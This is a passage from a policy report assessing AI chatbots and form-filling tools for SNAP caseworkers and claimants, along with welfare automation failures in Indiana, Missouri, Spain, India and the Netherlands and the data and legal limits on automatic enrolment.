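Caseworkers also ignored good advice, which is called underreliance. On hard questions, those whose suggestions were all correct got 65% right, up from 22% without help, but they would have scored 100% by following every suggestion. Gosciak and colleagues found that improvements in caseworkers' accuracy levelled off once suggestions were about 80% accurate, which they call an "AI underreliance plateau".

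As tools improve, underreliance becomes the larger source of error. In the high-quality group, the average caseworker got about 11 of the 45 questions wrong, although only about one of the suggestions she saw was wrong. At least ten of her mistakes therefore came despite a correct suggestion.

The researchers put this down to a lack of trust, but there are other possible causes. Each suggestion explained an answer without identifying an option, so participants had to match the explanation to the right choice themselves, and some may have misread it. They spent a median of about 37 seconds on each question.

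Inattention seems a weaker explanation. Halfway through, the researchers checked attention by instructing participants to pick an odd answer to one question, and 37% missed the instruction. But people who passed this check did about as well with high-quality suggestions (77%) as the whole group (76%). Wrong suggestions misled them just as badly, cutting their accuracy on easy questions from 79% to 24%.

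An assistant should help people judge which of its answers to trust. Warning users that a chatbot can make mistakes may reduce their trust in correct answers too. Showing the source passage seems more promising because caseworkers can check the answer against it. The experiment can't show whether citations help, because its simulated suggestions had none, unlike the answers from Nava's real assistant. Gosciak and colleagues are testing citations separately.

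### How close the test came to the job

The experiment probably made suggestions look more useful than they would be in an office. The researchers asked participants not to look anything up, but 63% of participants said they used Google at work at least once a day. A caseworker with a search engine would presumably score higher than the 49% that participants managed from memory, so an assistant would add less.

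The multiple-choice format also helped the chatbot. Nava's real assistant got 85% of the study's questions right in that format, but 76% when it had to write its own answer without the options. Sometimes it focused on a minor detail and never answered the question. In practice, a caseworker also has to type the question and may have to rephrase it. The study removed that step, but suggestions still saved no time (a median of 37 seconds per question, compared with 38), and participants did not report significantly less mental effort.

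For each question, experts chose the most helpful correct suggestion and the most plausible wrong one. This probably exaggerates both the benefit of good suggestions and the harm of bad ones.

The questions were also harder than usual, and participants said that only about half resembled situations they met from day to day. Caseworkers mostly get routine questions right, so suggestions on those questions have less room to improve answers and more room to introduce errors.

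The experiment measured answers on a test. It did not follow any clients, so it can't show whether more people would have applied for SNAP or received it. More accurate caseworkers will sometimes correctly tell clients that they don't qualify, which wouldn't increase take-up.

### Where the "40%" comes from

Nava's own summary, *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers* by Chen, Esposito and colleagues, estimates that the chatbot improves accuracy by an average of 40%. This larger-sounding figure comes from the same experiment, in which accuracy rose by 21.4 percentage points.

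The two figures are roughly compatible because the 40% is a relative increase and the 21.4 points is an absolute one. A rise of 21.4 points from a base of 49% is a 44% increase (21.4 ÷ 49), which Chen and colleagues seem to have rounded down. A reader could easily take the 40% to mean 40 points, which would put caseworkers at 89% instead of the 70% they averaged.

Both numbers depend on how the researchers divided the participants. They deliberately put more people in the high-quality groups, so 51 of the 94 saw suggestions that were at least 96% accurate. The relative gain was 16% with low-quality suggestions and 56% with high-quality ones. Nava's assistant scored between 76% and 82% on the sets of questions participants answered, around the gap between the low-quality and medium-quality groups, so its effect would probably fall between theirs too, at 8 to 24 points.

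Participants saw simulated suggestions, so the 40% also doesn't measure the chatbot in use. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* repeats the figure and adds that the tool reduced the effort of learning the rules, a finding that Chen and colleagues themselves call inconclusive.

### Fourteen weeks with the real tool

In a separate trial, 61 caseworkers at six organisations in Los Angeles County could use the real assistant for 14 weeks inside Benefit Navigator, a website made by the nonprofit Amplifi that helps caseworkers find benefits for clients. The researchers compared them with caseworkers who had no access, but did not assign access at random.

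About 65% of those with access used the assistant, and they typed an average of 14 questions each, or about one a week. Use declined over time. It was higher at organisations that took an active part in training. It was also higher at organisations that see many clients briefly than at those that support the same families for months.

In the pilot, 40% of users said they would recommend the assistant. Its Net Promoter Score (the share who would recommend it minus the share who would not) was 11, which implies that about 29% would not. The assistant's answers averaged a 10th to 12th grade reading level. That is easier than the policy manuals but harder than the 8th grade level recommended for this kind of material, so caseworkers would often need to reword answers for clients.

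Chen and colleagues found some signs that the assistant reduced the effort and stress of learning the rules, but the sample was small and many caseworkers didn't complete the final survey. The published findings don't cover clients' applications or awards.

Nava PBC's *Learning how caseworkers use our AI-powered chatbot* (2025) gives some reasons for low use. Some caseworkers checked benefits only once or twice a month and forgot that the chatbot existed. Others already knew the answer, or found it quicker to give out a phone number. Caseworkers also wanted local information that the chatbot lacked, such as nearby shelters. Some worried that its rules were out of date and asked for a date on every answer.

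Low use isn't necessarily a bad sign. Users in the pilot consulted the assistant about once a week, and about half of the participants in the experiment said they met a question they couldn't answer at least that often. If the pilot's users consulted it mainly when stuck, they were using it where the experiment suggests it helps most, but the published results don't show which questions they asked.

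### Tools for staff who decide cases

Caseworkers at government agencies decide whether a claim succeeds. Code for America, the nonprofit behind the GetCTC tax website, is working with the AI company Anthropic on an assistant for these caseworkers. Route Fifty's *Anthropic and nonprofit partner to streamline benefits administration with AI* (2026) describes the first tool, the SNAP Policy Navigator, which the partners announced in May 2026.

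A caseworker can ask the tool, which runs on Anthropic's Claude, for example, how a change in income affects a client's benefit. It searches federal regulations, state manuals and policy directives, then replies with citations and suggested next steps. It explains the policy but leaves the decision to the caseworker. This protects against some errors, but a caseworker who accepts a wrong explanation will probably make the wrong decision. Code for America's *Our Anthropic partnership* sets out the aims of the pilot but gives no results.

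States have a strong financial reason to want such tools, because the federal budget law of 2025 makes them pay more towards SNAP if they make more payment errors. Auditors find those errors by checking a sample of cases, and they don't count it as an error when an eligible person never finishes an application. An agency could therefore use AI to improve its error rate without enrolling any more eligible people. Some states already use AI to look for errors, and the journalist Rebecca Plevin warns of the risks in Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026).

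The same pressure can lead to tools that might help claimants. In Pennsylvania, Nava had six weeks to build a service that checks uploaded documents before a caseworker sees them, according to *Six Weeks to Launch*, an October 2026 episode of the podcast Civic Tech Chat. If a claimant learns at once that her payslip is unreadable, she can send another copy before the deadline and avoid a procedural denial. But if the service rejects a good document, it creates another hurdle. Publishing the number of procedural denials before and after the service was introduced would be useful.

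In Washington, DC, seven caseworkers and four supervisors spent four weeks trying a browser extension for processing SNAP cases, and processing time fell by around 13%, according to Code for America's *Shoulder to Shoulder*. Faster processing should get money to people sooner, but the pilot was very small.

### Filling in the form

Nava and Amplifi have also built an assistant that does much of the typing when a caseworker completes an application. Route Fifty's *Open-source AI assistant shows promise for California caseworkers’ service delivery* describes a pilot with about a dozen staff at the Children and Families Commission in Riverside County, east of Los Angeles.

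The tool first scans a form and lists any missing information, so the caseworker can ask the family for it at the start. It then searches the organisation's databases and fills in fields, marking the ones it completed and explaining where each entry came from. The caseworker corrects mistakes and approves the application before it is submitted.

A tool that fills in forms is more likely to raise take-up than one that only answers questions, because trials of personal help suggest that the effort of applying stops many people from claiming. Nava PBC's *Form-Filling Assistant* explains that such a tool can also work across several benefit websites. That might have helped in France, where social workers couldn't start applications for another agency's health benefits.

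Caseworkers may approve a wrong entry as readily as participants in the Los Angeles experiment accepted a wrong suggestion. Marking the fields may help, but a caseworker who has approved 50 correct forms may not check the next one carefully. A wrong income figure could lead to a refusal, or to an overpayment that the family later has to return.

Staff in Riverside liked the tool, and one told Route Fifty that it left more time to talk to clients. Caseworkers have since finished piloting it on real families' applications, and Nava presented the results at an online event on 27 August 2026. *Nava Labs Demo Day* (2026), Nava PBC's announcement of the event, contains no figures. To show an effect on take-up, Nava would need to compare how many applications succeeded with and without the tool, or measure how many more families the same staff could help with it.

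### Chatbots that claimants use themselves

Claimants who consult a chatbot directly may have no caseworker to notice a mistake. They also tend to want different things from it than caseworkers do. Code for America's *Designing Chatbots That Improve the Experience of Accessing Benefits* reports that nearly half of the people who used Wanda, the virtual assistant for New York's WIC programme for mothers and young children, thought they were starting their application. Some of them may have left believing they had applied.

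Code for America and the state tried adding live chat with staff for people with harder questions. But local agencies run WIC in New York, and the state's chat staff couldn't see the agencies' systems, so they often had to send people elsewhere. The state dropped the idea and worked on improving Wanda and the website instead. Louisiana's experience was similar, in that families whose applications were passed on still had to attend an appointment at a local clinic.

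Maryland's Summer EBT chatbot has a narrower purpose. It tells parents whether their children will get the benefit automatically or need to apply, and lets them update their address, which could determine whether a payment card arrives. Code for America doesn't report how many families used the chatbot or how many more children got the benefit as a result. Code for America also notes that a chatbot like this can use prepared answers, without a language model.

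California went further in September 2026 and introduced AskCA, an AI tool for residents (Governor of California, *Government, made easier*, 2026). The useful measure will be how many users go on to complete a claim.

### Checking the answers, or checking the rules

Researchers at Georgetown University's Beeck Center tested how well language models handle benefit rules. They asked web-based chatbots about SNAP and Medicaid, and gave GPT-4o the official policy documents of seven states. The chatbots had mixed results and often gave wrong information in a confident tone. The models in those tests are now old, so their error rates are weak evidence about current models. The confident tone may matter for longer, because caseworkers in Los Angeles were poor at judging which suggestions were right.

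The Beeck Center also tried using models to turn written policy into the kind of code that runs online eligibility calculators. This worked better when the rules were simple and the instructions detailed. An advantage over chatbots is that experts can check the code once and then apply it to everyone, whereas a chatbot writes a new answer each time. But people who use a correct calculator still have to make the claim themselves, and the French calculator had no detectable effect on take-up.

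A chatbot also has to find out what it needs to know from whatever people tell it, whereas a calculator asks its questions in a fixed order. *Food4All* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested this skill in AI agents that refer people to food pantries, meals and baby food in Indiana. Another model played the person asking for help, and in some conversations it rambled, acted impatient, gave incomplete answers or contradicted itself. The agent had to work out the person's needs, location and available documents, then search a database of 686 services.

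Across 300 conversations, the best of six models recommended a suitable service 96% of the time and the worst 31%. Some models found a suitable service but did not recommend it. One had a good match in its search results in 94% of conversations but recommended it in only 69%.

These referrals were simulated, so nobody in the study received any food. The researchers began with 2,422 food services in Indiana and kept only the 28% with clear opening times, eligibility rules and document requirements. A real person would have to rely on the other entries too. The services were mostly local charities, not government benefits.

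### People whose SNAP deposit had stopped

Propel, a company whose app lets people check their SNAP balance, has tested whether an assistant helps people get money back. More than 5 million people use the app each month, and about 200,000 of them do not receive an expected deposit. The app detects this from the pattern of earlier deposits and tells the user.

Guarino explains in *Using AI to help SNAP recipients diagnose and restore lost benefits*, which describes his work for Propel, that most interruptions in SNAP benefits happen when recipients have to show they still qualify. Most recipients must send in a report about six months after applying or renewing, and recertify once a year. Propel calls it churn when people who still qualify lose benefits because of a problem with one of these steps.

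Propel can't observe churn directly, though, because its app records that a deposit is missing but not whether the household still qualifies. Some of the 200,000 will have correctly lost their benefit after taking a better-paid job, so the number of people who churn must be lower.

People whose benefits stop often call the state and wait on hold, or file a new application, which can take 30 days to process. A smaller step would often be enough, such as signing a form they had left unsigned or sending in a late payslip. California, for instance, restores benefits if a household submits its six-month report up to a month late. Propel's tools aimed to help people find out why their benefits had stopped and choose the smallest step that would restore them.

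In its first test, Propel gave about 1,300 people in California a series of on-screen questions that led to the most likely solution. Staff edited the questions and the logic, and AI wrote the code. Users did not interact with a language model, so this was a test of a well-designed form that AI had made quicker to build.

The second test, in spring 2025, used an AI chat assistant, which helped about 1,000 people across the country. It used a written help guide and replied according to each user's state. Of the people offered it, 53% used it. When one user began writing in Haitian Creole, the assistant replied in Creole, although nobody had planned for that. It passed problems it couldn't solve to Propel's staff, who contacted the user.

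Propel compared both groups with randomly chosen control groups. Guarino reports that people who were offered help got their next deposit sooner and were more likely to have their benefits restored in the same month. He calls the improvements "modest but meaningful". Both outcomes are about money received, so these tests are more relevant to take-up than the Los Angeles experiment or pilot.

But Guarino doesn't publish effect sizes, margins of error or the size of the control groups, which matter with samples this small. Suppose Propel compared 1,000 people who were offered help with 1,000 who were not, and half of the control group got their benefits back within the month. The difference would have to be more than about four percentage points for researchers to be fairly confident that it wasn't due to chance. Guarino doesn't say whether the modest gains were that large.

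It's also unclear whom Propel compared. A fair comparison would be between everyone offered the tool, including the 47% who ignored the chat, and everyone in the control group. Comparing only the people who used it would favour the tool, because they were probably more determined to fix the problem. Since staff took over the difficult cases, any gain in the chat test is the combined effect of the assistant and the staff.

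Propel is reporting on its own product, and the write-up also advertises jobs at the company. Guarino suggests that AI can also shorten waits at state call centres, but he doesn't report measuring any calls. Propel has the deposit records and the control groups, so it could settle most of these doubts by publishing the numbers.

### When the next step is a phone call

An AI assistant that answers questions correctly or helps someone complete a perfect form may still not get them benefits. SNAP applicants also have to complete an interview, and in Missouri many couldn't get through to have one. *Due Process on Hold* (Daw, Pache and Zhou, 2026) uses evidence from a court case about the state's call centre. Nearly half of all refused applications were procedural denials, and callers gave up on 32% of the calls that reached the interview queue.

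Daw and colleagues argue that a backlog at a SNAP call centre produces more calls, because people who need food assistance ring again, whereas customers who give up on a shop or bank may go elsewhere. If they are right, an assistant that resolves simple problems without a call could shorten the queue, helping even people who never use it. One that tells every user to ring the office as a precaution could lengthen the queue for everyone. Comparing users with non-users would miss both effects, because the two groups share the same phone line.

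Daw and colleagues cite a field experiment in Los Angeles, led by Giannella, that let SNAP applicants phone for their interview when it suited them instead of waiting for an appointment. This increased approvals by 6%.

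## Automation that cut enrolment

Missouri applicants lost food assistance because nobody answered the phone in time. Indiana had the same problem in 2007, when it replaced local caseworkers with call centres and a system for uploading documents. Economists have since measured how many people there stopped receiving benefits.

### Indiana hands its casework to IBM

In December 2006 Indiana signed a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract with IBM to modernise its welfare system. The governor, Mitch Daniels, wanted to reduce fraud and costs and let people apply online or by phone. About 1,500 of the welfare agency's 2,200 employees moved to IBM's call centres. The new system started in 12 mostly rural counties in October 2007 and reached 59 of the state's 92 counties by May 2008. The state then halted the expansion because the system worked badly.

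*Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* (Wu and Meyer, 2023) describes how people's dealings with the agency changed. Before, a local caseworker guided each family on a list through the process. Under IBM, software put each task in a queue for whichever worker was free, so a claimant spoke to a different person every time she called. No algorithm decided who qualified, and state officials still made the final decisions.

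Claimants also had to resend all their documents for scanning, including papers the county office already had. Staff often treated a mistake on a form as a refusal to cooperate, and the letter denying benefits did not identify the mistake. About 11,000 documents were waiting for processing in December 2007. By early 2009 nearly 283,000 had gone missing. Some call-centre workers recommended denying applications early to improve their timeliness figures.

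One woman lost her benefits after missing her renewal interview, even though she had phoned to explain that she was in hospital with terminal cancer. Her case comes from the state's lawsuit against IBM, in which the state had a strong incentive to pick the worst examples.

### Comparing the counties

Because the expansion stopped partway, Wu and Meyer could compare the 59 automated counties with those that kept their caseworkers. They left out the two most populous counties, which include Indianapolis and part of the Chicago area, because no automated county resembled them. They used difference-in-differences, as Shepard and Wagner did in their study of Massachusetts.

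One year after a county switched, enrolment was lower than it would otherwise have been by 15% in SNAP, 4% in Medicaid and 24% in TANF, the small cash programme for poor families with children.

These falls are relative to enrolment in the other counties. The 2008 recession was pushing more people onto SNAP everywhere, so the totals alone would have hidden much of the damage. For example, if enrolment grew by 20% in the other counties and by 2% in the automated ones, that would be a 15% fall (1.02 ÷ 1.20 = 0.85). Six months after the switch, the share of people on SNAP had fallen by 10% in the first 12 counties but by 3% or less in the rest.

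The automated counties were poorer and more rural than the other counties, so the recession could have affected them differently. But SNAP enrolment in the two groups had moved in parallel for 18 years before the switch, and their unemployment rates kept moving together afterwards. Also comparing the automated counties with border counties in neighbouring states gave similar results.

Wu and Meyer also built a "synthetic Indiana", a weighted average of other states whose SNAP numbers had tracked Indiana's before 2007. Indiana's numbers fell at most about 10% below it. The automated counties had 48% of the state's caseload, so if they accounted for the whole gap, they lost about 20%. That is more than the county comparison found, though comparing whole states is a cruder method.

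The Medicaid result is the least certain. IBM switched whole regions at a time, and when Wu and Meyer allow for that, the estimate could be due to chance. They also checked programmes that IBM did not handle. Enrolment in Social Security and Medicare barely changed, but enrolment in SSI, the disability and old-age payment, fell by 2% to 3%. Wu and Meyer suggest that people no longer had a caseworker to tell them about SSI. They may be right, but the fall is about as large as the average Medicaid effect over three years (2.8%), so a small difference between the counties could explain both.

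### Joining and renewing

Because the records follow nearly 3 million people month by month, Wu and Meyer could distinguish people who never enrolled in a programme from people who enrolled and later came off it. The table gives their estimates for the three years after the switch. The last two columns, calculated from their figures, show the approximate monthly effect per 1,000 people on the programme.

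| | Chance of joining in a month | Chance of leaving in a month | Fewer people joining | More people leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNAP | 0.85%, down by 6% | 5.9%, up by 12% | 6 | 7 |
| TANF | 0.18%, down by 16% | 11.0%, up by 10% | 22 | 10 |
| Medicaid | 0.52%, down by 7% | 3.0%, up by 1% (could be chance) | 2 | Under 1 |

The fall in SNAP enrolment came about equally from fewer people joining and more people leaving. The drop in joining lasted only about six months, probably because of churn, in which people who had left the programme rejoined and inflated the joining figures.

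Wu and Meyer emphasise the effect on people leaving the programmes because it differed so much from one programme to another. They attribute the differences to how often people must prove they still qualify: every six months for TANF, every six to twelve for SNAP and every twelve for Medicaid. TANF recipients must also report every change in income.

To test whether TANF enrolment fell more because TANF families were worse at coping with the new system, the researchers followed 31,500 people who were on all three programmes just before the switch. In this group TANF enrolment fell by 10%, SNAP by 4.5% and Medicaid by a negligible 0.5%. The same people kept one benefit and lost another, so the programmes' procedures must explain most of the difference. But this test covers only people who were already enrolled, and by the rough calculation in the table, the larger part of TANF's loss came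 from families who never enrolled.

### Who dropped out

Wu and Meyer linked the benefit records to tax returns from before the switch to measure recipients' earlier incomes. The people who left SNAP in the automated counties were worse off than those who left elsewhere. Their earlier incomes were 8% lower, their benefits were larger, and they were 5% more likely to have a disabled person in the household.

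The opposite happened at the application stage. New recipients in the automated counties had incomes 9% lower than new recipients elsewhere, which means the people who gave up or failed were relatively well off.

On average, the people left on SNAP were slightly poorer than before, so judging by the average recipient, the obstacles would seem to have improved targeting. Wu and Meyer think the obstacles put off both the least needy and the most needy. The least needy are mainly new applicants, while people still on a benefit at renewal tend to need it most and have more to lose.

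The difference between applying for a benefit and renewing it could explain some of the conflicting evidence on ordeals. Help with applications in Pennsylvania brought in people who were less needy than those who enrolled unaided. Homonoff and Somerville (2021), in *Program Recertification Costs*, studied renewal instead. Some SNAP recipients got a later interview date than others, which left them less time to rebook a missed interview. The later dates cut successful renewals by 22%, which would not have happened if everyone who failed to renew were ineligible. Most of those who lost SNAP this way were soon back, but a quarter stayed off for more than a year.

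The fall in Indiana's enrolment does not show how many eligible people missed out, and Wu and Meyer have no direct count of them. Some of the missing recipients probably did not qualify, since the share of SNAP cases that were overpaid fell sharply in Indiana after 2008 compared with the rest of the country. But low income and disability are eligibility criteria for these programmes, so it is hard to believe that many of the people who lost benefits at renewal had become ineligible.

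Enrolment fell more in counties with high poverty. It also fell more in counties that switched first, which used the system for longer and had less warning of its problems.

### After the contract ended

Indiana cancelled the contract in December 2009 and moved decisions back to local offices, with more face-to-face contact. SNAP enrolment in the automated counties began to recover around the time IBM agreed to a plan of corrections. Four years after the system closed, SNAP enrolment was still 3% lower than elsewhere, though that difference could be due to chance. Medicaid enrolment was still 2% lower. The gap in TANF had disappeared, but adults in Indiana can get TANF for only 24 months, so most of those who lost it in 2008 would have been off it by then anyway.

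The state and IBM sued each other. Law360 (2012) quoted the trial judge as saying, "Neither party deserves to win this case." He blamed government policy as well as the company, but ruled that the state had not proved a serious enough breach of contract. Four years later, Indiana's Supreme Court reversed that finding and rejected the recession as an excuse (Smith, 2016). After a second round of appeals, the court's decision in *International Business Machines Corporation v. State of Indiana* (2019) left IBM owing $78.2 million, which went to the state rather than to the people who had lost benefits.

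Most of the damages covered the cost of the replacement system. One judge objected, unsuccessfully, that IBM had agreed to build a centralised system, whereas the replacement needed extra offices and staff that were never in the contract. His description shows that Indiana fixed its automated system largely by hiring staff and renting offices.

### How a busy phone line becomes a refusal

Missouri's SNAP system failed in a similar way, and here too the software made no decisions about eligibility. The state has federal permission not to book interviews. Instead, it sends applicants a letter telling them to phone within five days. Anyone who has not had an interview within 30 days of applying can be turned down, even if they tried to call.

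Many did try to call, and one plaintiff phoned ten times in three days. In May 2024, the US District Court for the Western District of Missouri found it undisputed in *Holmes v. Knodell* that the phone system was overwhelmed. Little had improved by March 2025, when callers to the interview line waited 50 minutes on average and one waited for over six hours, according to the same court's *Holmes v. Bax* (2025). The line turned away more than 50,000 calls that month before they reached the queue.

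Daw and colleagues argue that unanswered callers ring back and lengthen the queue, and they built a mathematical model of this. In the model, someone who gives up waiting calls again within hours, calls again about nine working days later, or never calls again, which counts as a procedural denial. Callers who get through either finish their application or have to ring back later, for instance because a payslip was missing. Those who are approved return after six months to renew and join the same queue as new applicants.

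When the line is permanently overloaded, the number of people lost settles at

people lost per day = new applicants per day − (successful calls per day × share of enrolled people who leave SNAP without calling to renew)

The term in brackets is the capacity left for new applicants after renewals. Suppose 400 new people a day need an interview, staff complete 1,000 successful calls, and 70% of the people enrolled come back to renew. Renewals take up 700 of the calls, which leaves 300 for new applicants, so 100 people a day are refused. With 10% more staff there would be 1,100 successful calls, including 330 for new applicants, and refusals would fall by 30%, to 70 a day.

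Making each call 10% more productive has the same effect in the model and probably costs less. Having people renew less often may help even more. If they renewed once a year instead of every six months, more of them would have left the programme before their renewal was due, because of a new job, for instance. In this example, the share who call to renew would fall from 70% to about 54%, and staff would have room for all 400 new applicants.

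### What more staff or automation could change

Daw and colleagues fitted the model to records from four Missouri call centres for 2021 to 2023. They estimate that one centre, which had 52 staff, would need 194 to bring the average wait below a minute. The formula mentioned in federal guidance, which assumes that people who hang up never call back, gives 125. At a quieter centre, where few callers hung up, both methods gave 58.

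Missouri had said it needed at least 150 more staff to reach the standard of private call centres. Daw and colleagues estimate that the state could get waits below two minutes with no new staff if it shortened calls by 75% or let people renew once a year. With 50 more staff, halving the length of calls would be enough. These estimates come from curves for the centre with 52 staff, where 50 more would nearly double the workforce.

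Cutting call times by 75% would reduce a 22-minute conversation to under six minutes, which seems too short for a reliable interview. If hurried staff missed things, more people would have to ring back. Software could shorten some calls by answering simple questions or collecting documents beforehand, but it can't take over the interviews because federal rules reserve eligibility work for civil servants. Extending the renewal period may need a change in federal policy.

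The model's predictions are untested. The call records don't show how many people who hang up never call again, so Daw and colleagues tried a range of values. The ranking of the options stayed the same, but the predicted waiting times changed. The model also undercounts refusals because it leaves out people who are refused after calling for 30 days without getting through.

In May 2025, a judge in Missouri ordered the state to answer 90% of callers within 20 minutes. The order also barred the state from rejecting applicants for a missed interview if they had made a reasonable effort, such as calling twice and waiting more than 15 minutes each time. This second rule needs no extra staff and doesn't shorten the queue, but it stops people from losing their applications because of the wait.

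The order also limits refusals for missed interviews to 20% of all applications. The judge gave the existing figure as 48% of applications, but Daw and colleagues describe a similar figure as a share of refusals, which seems more likely. NCLEJ's *SNAP Advocates Defend Victories in Lawsuit Over Missouri SNAP Dysfunction* (2025), a press release from the plaintiffs' lawyers, says that 37% of refusals in September 2025 were solely for missed interviews. If the state refuses fewer than 54% of applications, 37% of refusals is less than 20% of applications, so Missouri could meet the target while still making more than a third of its refusals for missed interviews rather than ineligibility.

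The state appealed. It had told the court that it lacked the resources to do more, although the federal government pays for all SNAP benefits and half of the running costs. In November 2026, more Missourians were applying for SNAP and fewer were getting approved, according to *As holidays approach, more Missourians are applying for SNAP* (Cunningham, 2026). Advocates there question whether added paperwork is keeping eligible people out.

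Software faults can be easier to repair. Daw and colleagues contrast Missouri with an earlier case, *Barry v. Lyon*, in which an automated match imposed a condition that is not in federal SNAP law. The remedy was to remove the match. The Medicaid systems that judged whole households together were similar, but took longer to fix.

### Spain's electricity discount

Portugal gives its electricity discount automatically, but people in Spain have to apply for theirs. The power company enters the application into BOSCO, government software that checks official records and reports whether the applicant qualifies.

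Civio, a Spanish foundation that investigates public bodies, obtained technical documents and test results for BOSCO. In 2019 it reported that the program was refusing people who qualified, including some widows and some large families. Large families were entitled to the discount at the time regardless of income, so missing income data should not have disqualified them.

The government refused to release the source code, and Civio sued. Two courts sided with the government, which argued that publishing the code would endanger security and intellectual property. In September 2025 Spain's Supreme Court overturned their rulings and ordered the government to give Civio access to the code.

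That took more than six years, and the case was only about access to the code, not whether any particular family should have had the discount. People whom the program had wrongly refused had to notice the mistake and complain, which is difficult when they have no way of knowing how it reached its answer.

### Ration cards and pensions in India

The Indian state of Telangana used a system called Samagra Vedika to find people who were too well off for subsidised food. It linked government databases by comparing details such as names and addresses. Al Jazeera reported in January 2024 that the family of Bismillah Bee, a widow in Hyderabad, lost its ration card because the system had confused her husband, a rickshaw puller, with a car owner who had a similar name.

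Telangana had cancelled about 1.9 million ration cards over several years, many without an in-person check. In 2022 India's Supreme Court told the state to review them. Of the roughly 206,000 cases that officials had re-examined, about 15,500 (7.5%) qualified. That isn't the error rate for all the cancelled cards, because it covers only people who asked for a review and leaves out families who had moved away or given up.

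The northern state of Haryana used a database of families to decide who should get a pension, and the database recorded some living people as dead. In 2022, Dhuli Chand, who was 102, rode through the streets in a mock wedding procession to prove that he was alive. According to state figures also reported by Al Jazeera, officials later reviewed about 63,000 pensions stopped because of the database and found that about 44,000 of the recipients (70%) were eligible.

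The matching was poor, but it did harm because officials acted on it before anyone had visited. A match with a car owner is a reasonable ground for a home visit. In both states, though, officials stopped the payment first, and the person who had lost it had to prove the records wrong.

### Childcare benefit in the Netherlands

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority, which pays childcare benefit, used a model to score claims by how likely they were to contain mistakes or fraud. Staff then examined the claims with the highest scores. One factor in the score was whether the parent was a Dutch citizen, and the country's data protection authority later ruled that using it was discriminatory.

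A high score led officials to investigate. They stopped payments during the investigation and asked parents for proof of what they had spent. If a document was missing, or a parent had not paid her own small share of the childcare costs, the authority could demand back the whole year's benefit, which might be tens of thousands of euros. The country's highest administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019.

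A parliamentary committee reported in December 2020 that parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice. It blamed ministers, parliament, the tax authority and the courts, and the government resigned the following month. The state has since promised at least €30,000 to each of the tens of thousands of parents it recognises as victims.

The software made some families much more likely to come under suspicion. But officials identified many other families without it, by investigating their childminding agencies, and made the same demands of them. More accurate software would not have helped a parent who had lost one receipt.

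## Data, law and trust: what limits automatic enrolment

Agencies that want to use records to pay people benefits often lack either the records or the legal power to use them that way. The Dutch tax authority, by contrast, had both the records and the legal power to demand a year's childcare benefit back over one missing receipt.

For a 2026 working paper, *Automating the Safety Net*, Scheffler, Jurow Kleiman and Hammond interviewed 28 policy experts, technologists and officials about why American programmes don't enrol more people automatically, and they summarise the answers in a post on Moynihan's newsletter. They chose people who had promoted automatic enrolment or helped to build it, and left out critics and claimants. The interviews are therefore a good guide to what goes wrong in setting up automatic enrolment, but they can't show whether it is worth doing or whether claimants want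 it.

### Four obstacles and some remedies

The first obstacle is the number of agencies. States, territories, tribes and sometimes counties run federally funded programmes, so officials have to make the same improvement many times. One interviewee said that raising California's rate of automatic Medicaid renewal would mean making the change 50 times and persuading 50 software vendors.

The second limit on automatic enrolment is the available data. Programmes define income and households differently, so one programme's records can be useless to another. Some benefits require an in-person assessment, and others depend on monthly or quarterly income that nobody reports to the government.

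Interviewees also said that states have too little money and too few technical staff to build new systems or maintain old ones. Finally, politicians have to see non-take-up as a problem, and many don't. One interviewee said, "Half of our system thinks that… nobody should have Medicaid ever."

The 28 interviews can't show which of these obstacles matter most, but some of the schemes already described give an idea. A federal team of six raised Medicaid renewals within months, mostly by repairing software, which suggests that technical capacity was the main limit in those states. Massachusetts had the data and a working system but ended its default to save money.

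Several proposed remedies reduce the need for data. Lawmakers could align programmes' definitions, or let an award from one programme qualify people for another, as a SNAP award does for Summer EBT. They could also treat everyone in a poor area as eligible, as some American schools do with free meals, though those schools then stop collecting the family forms that Summer EBT relies on.

Other interviewees wanted to give agencies more data through laws that state explicitly how agencies may use records, a standard data-sharing agreement, and a requirement for employers to report pay to the federal government every pay period. More recent pay data would help agencies find people who have just become poor, but also people whose pay has risen, so its effect on enrolment would depend on how agencies used it.

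Interviewees also recommended hiring engineers as public employees and planning for people the system enrols by mistake. Leadership can matter as much as money. One state official refused to adopt an easier way to file state taxes, then agreed two weeks later after a call from the governor.

### Records are thinnest for the poorest people

Linking more databases helps less than one might expect. *Automatic Enrollment in Health Insurance* (Holahan, Simpson and Levitis, 2024) uses a simulation model to estimate how many low-income Americans eligible for automatic enrolment would appear in four kinds of record.

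| Record | Income below 1.5 times the poverty line | Income from 1.5 to 2 times the poverty line |
|---|---|---|
| Tax return | 41% | 90% |
| SNAP | 33% | 11% |
| Unemployment insurance | 17% | 9% |
| Social Security income | 11% | 13% |
| At least one of the four | 71% | 93% |
| People eligible | 6.0 million | 1.3 million |

All four sources together would miss about 1.8 million people, about 1.7 million of them in the poorer group. Tax returns provide most of the coverage of people who are slightly better off, but fewer than half of the poorest eligible people file one. These are model estimates, and appearing in a record doesn't prove that someone qualifies.

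The amount of data an agency needs depends on the benefit's rules. Medicare Part B and Social Security come close to enrolling everyone automatically, and their take-up is nearly 100%. In the Netherlands, 0.04% of eligible people miss out on the state pension, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Memorie van toelichting* (2025), the explanatory memorandum to a bill on outreach. The pension office writes to people about four months before they reach pension age. But an estimated 30% of those eligible do not claim a means-tested supplement for pensioners with little other income, and 35% do not claim general social assistance.

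### Knowing about someone and being allowed to act

Even when the data exist, an agency may not be allowed to use them. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, lets organisations process personal data only for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, a principle known as purpose limitation. Information that a tax office collected to assess tax isn't necessarily available for finding people who are missing out on benefits.

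UWV, the Dutch agency that pays unemployment and disability benefits, also pays a top-up to people whose benefit leaves them below the social minimum. An estimated 38% of those entitled to the top-up alongside unemployment benefit don't receive it, and 68% of those entitled to it alongside the benefit for people disabled from a young age. To increase take-up, UWV combines the top-up application with the claim for unemployment benefit. But the government concluded that existing law gave no clear basis for the data processing involved, and accepted the practice only temporarily.

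The bill is meant to supply that basis. It would let UWV, the pension office (SVB) and municipalities use personal data to find people who are probably entitled to support, tell them so and help them apply. These agencies could fill in part of a form in advance or combine several applications. People would still have to claim, so the bill provides for targeted outreach rather than automatic enrolment.

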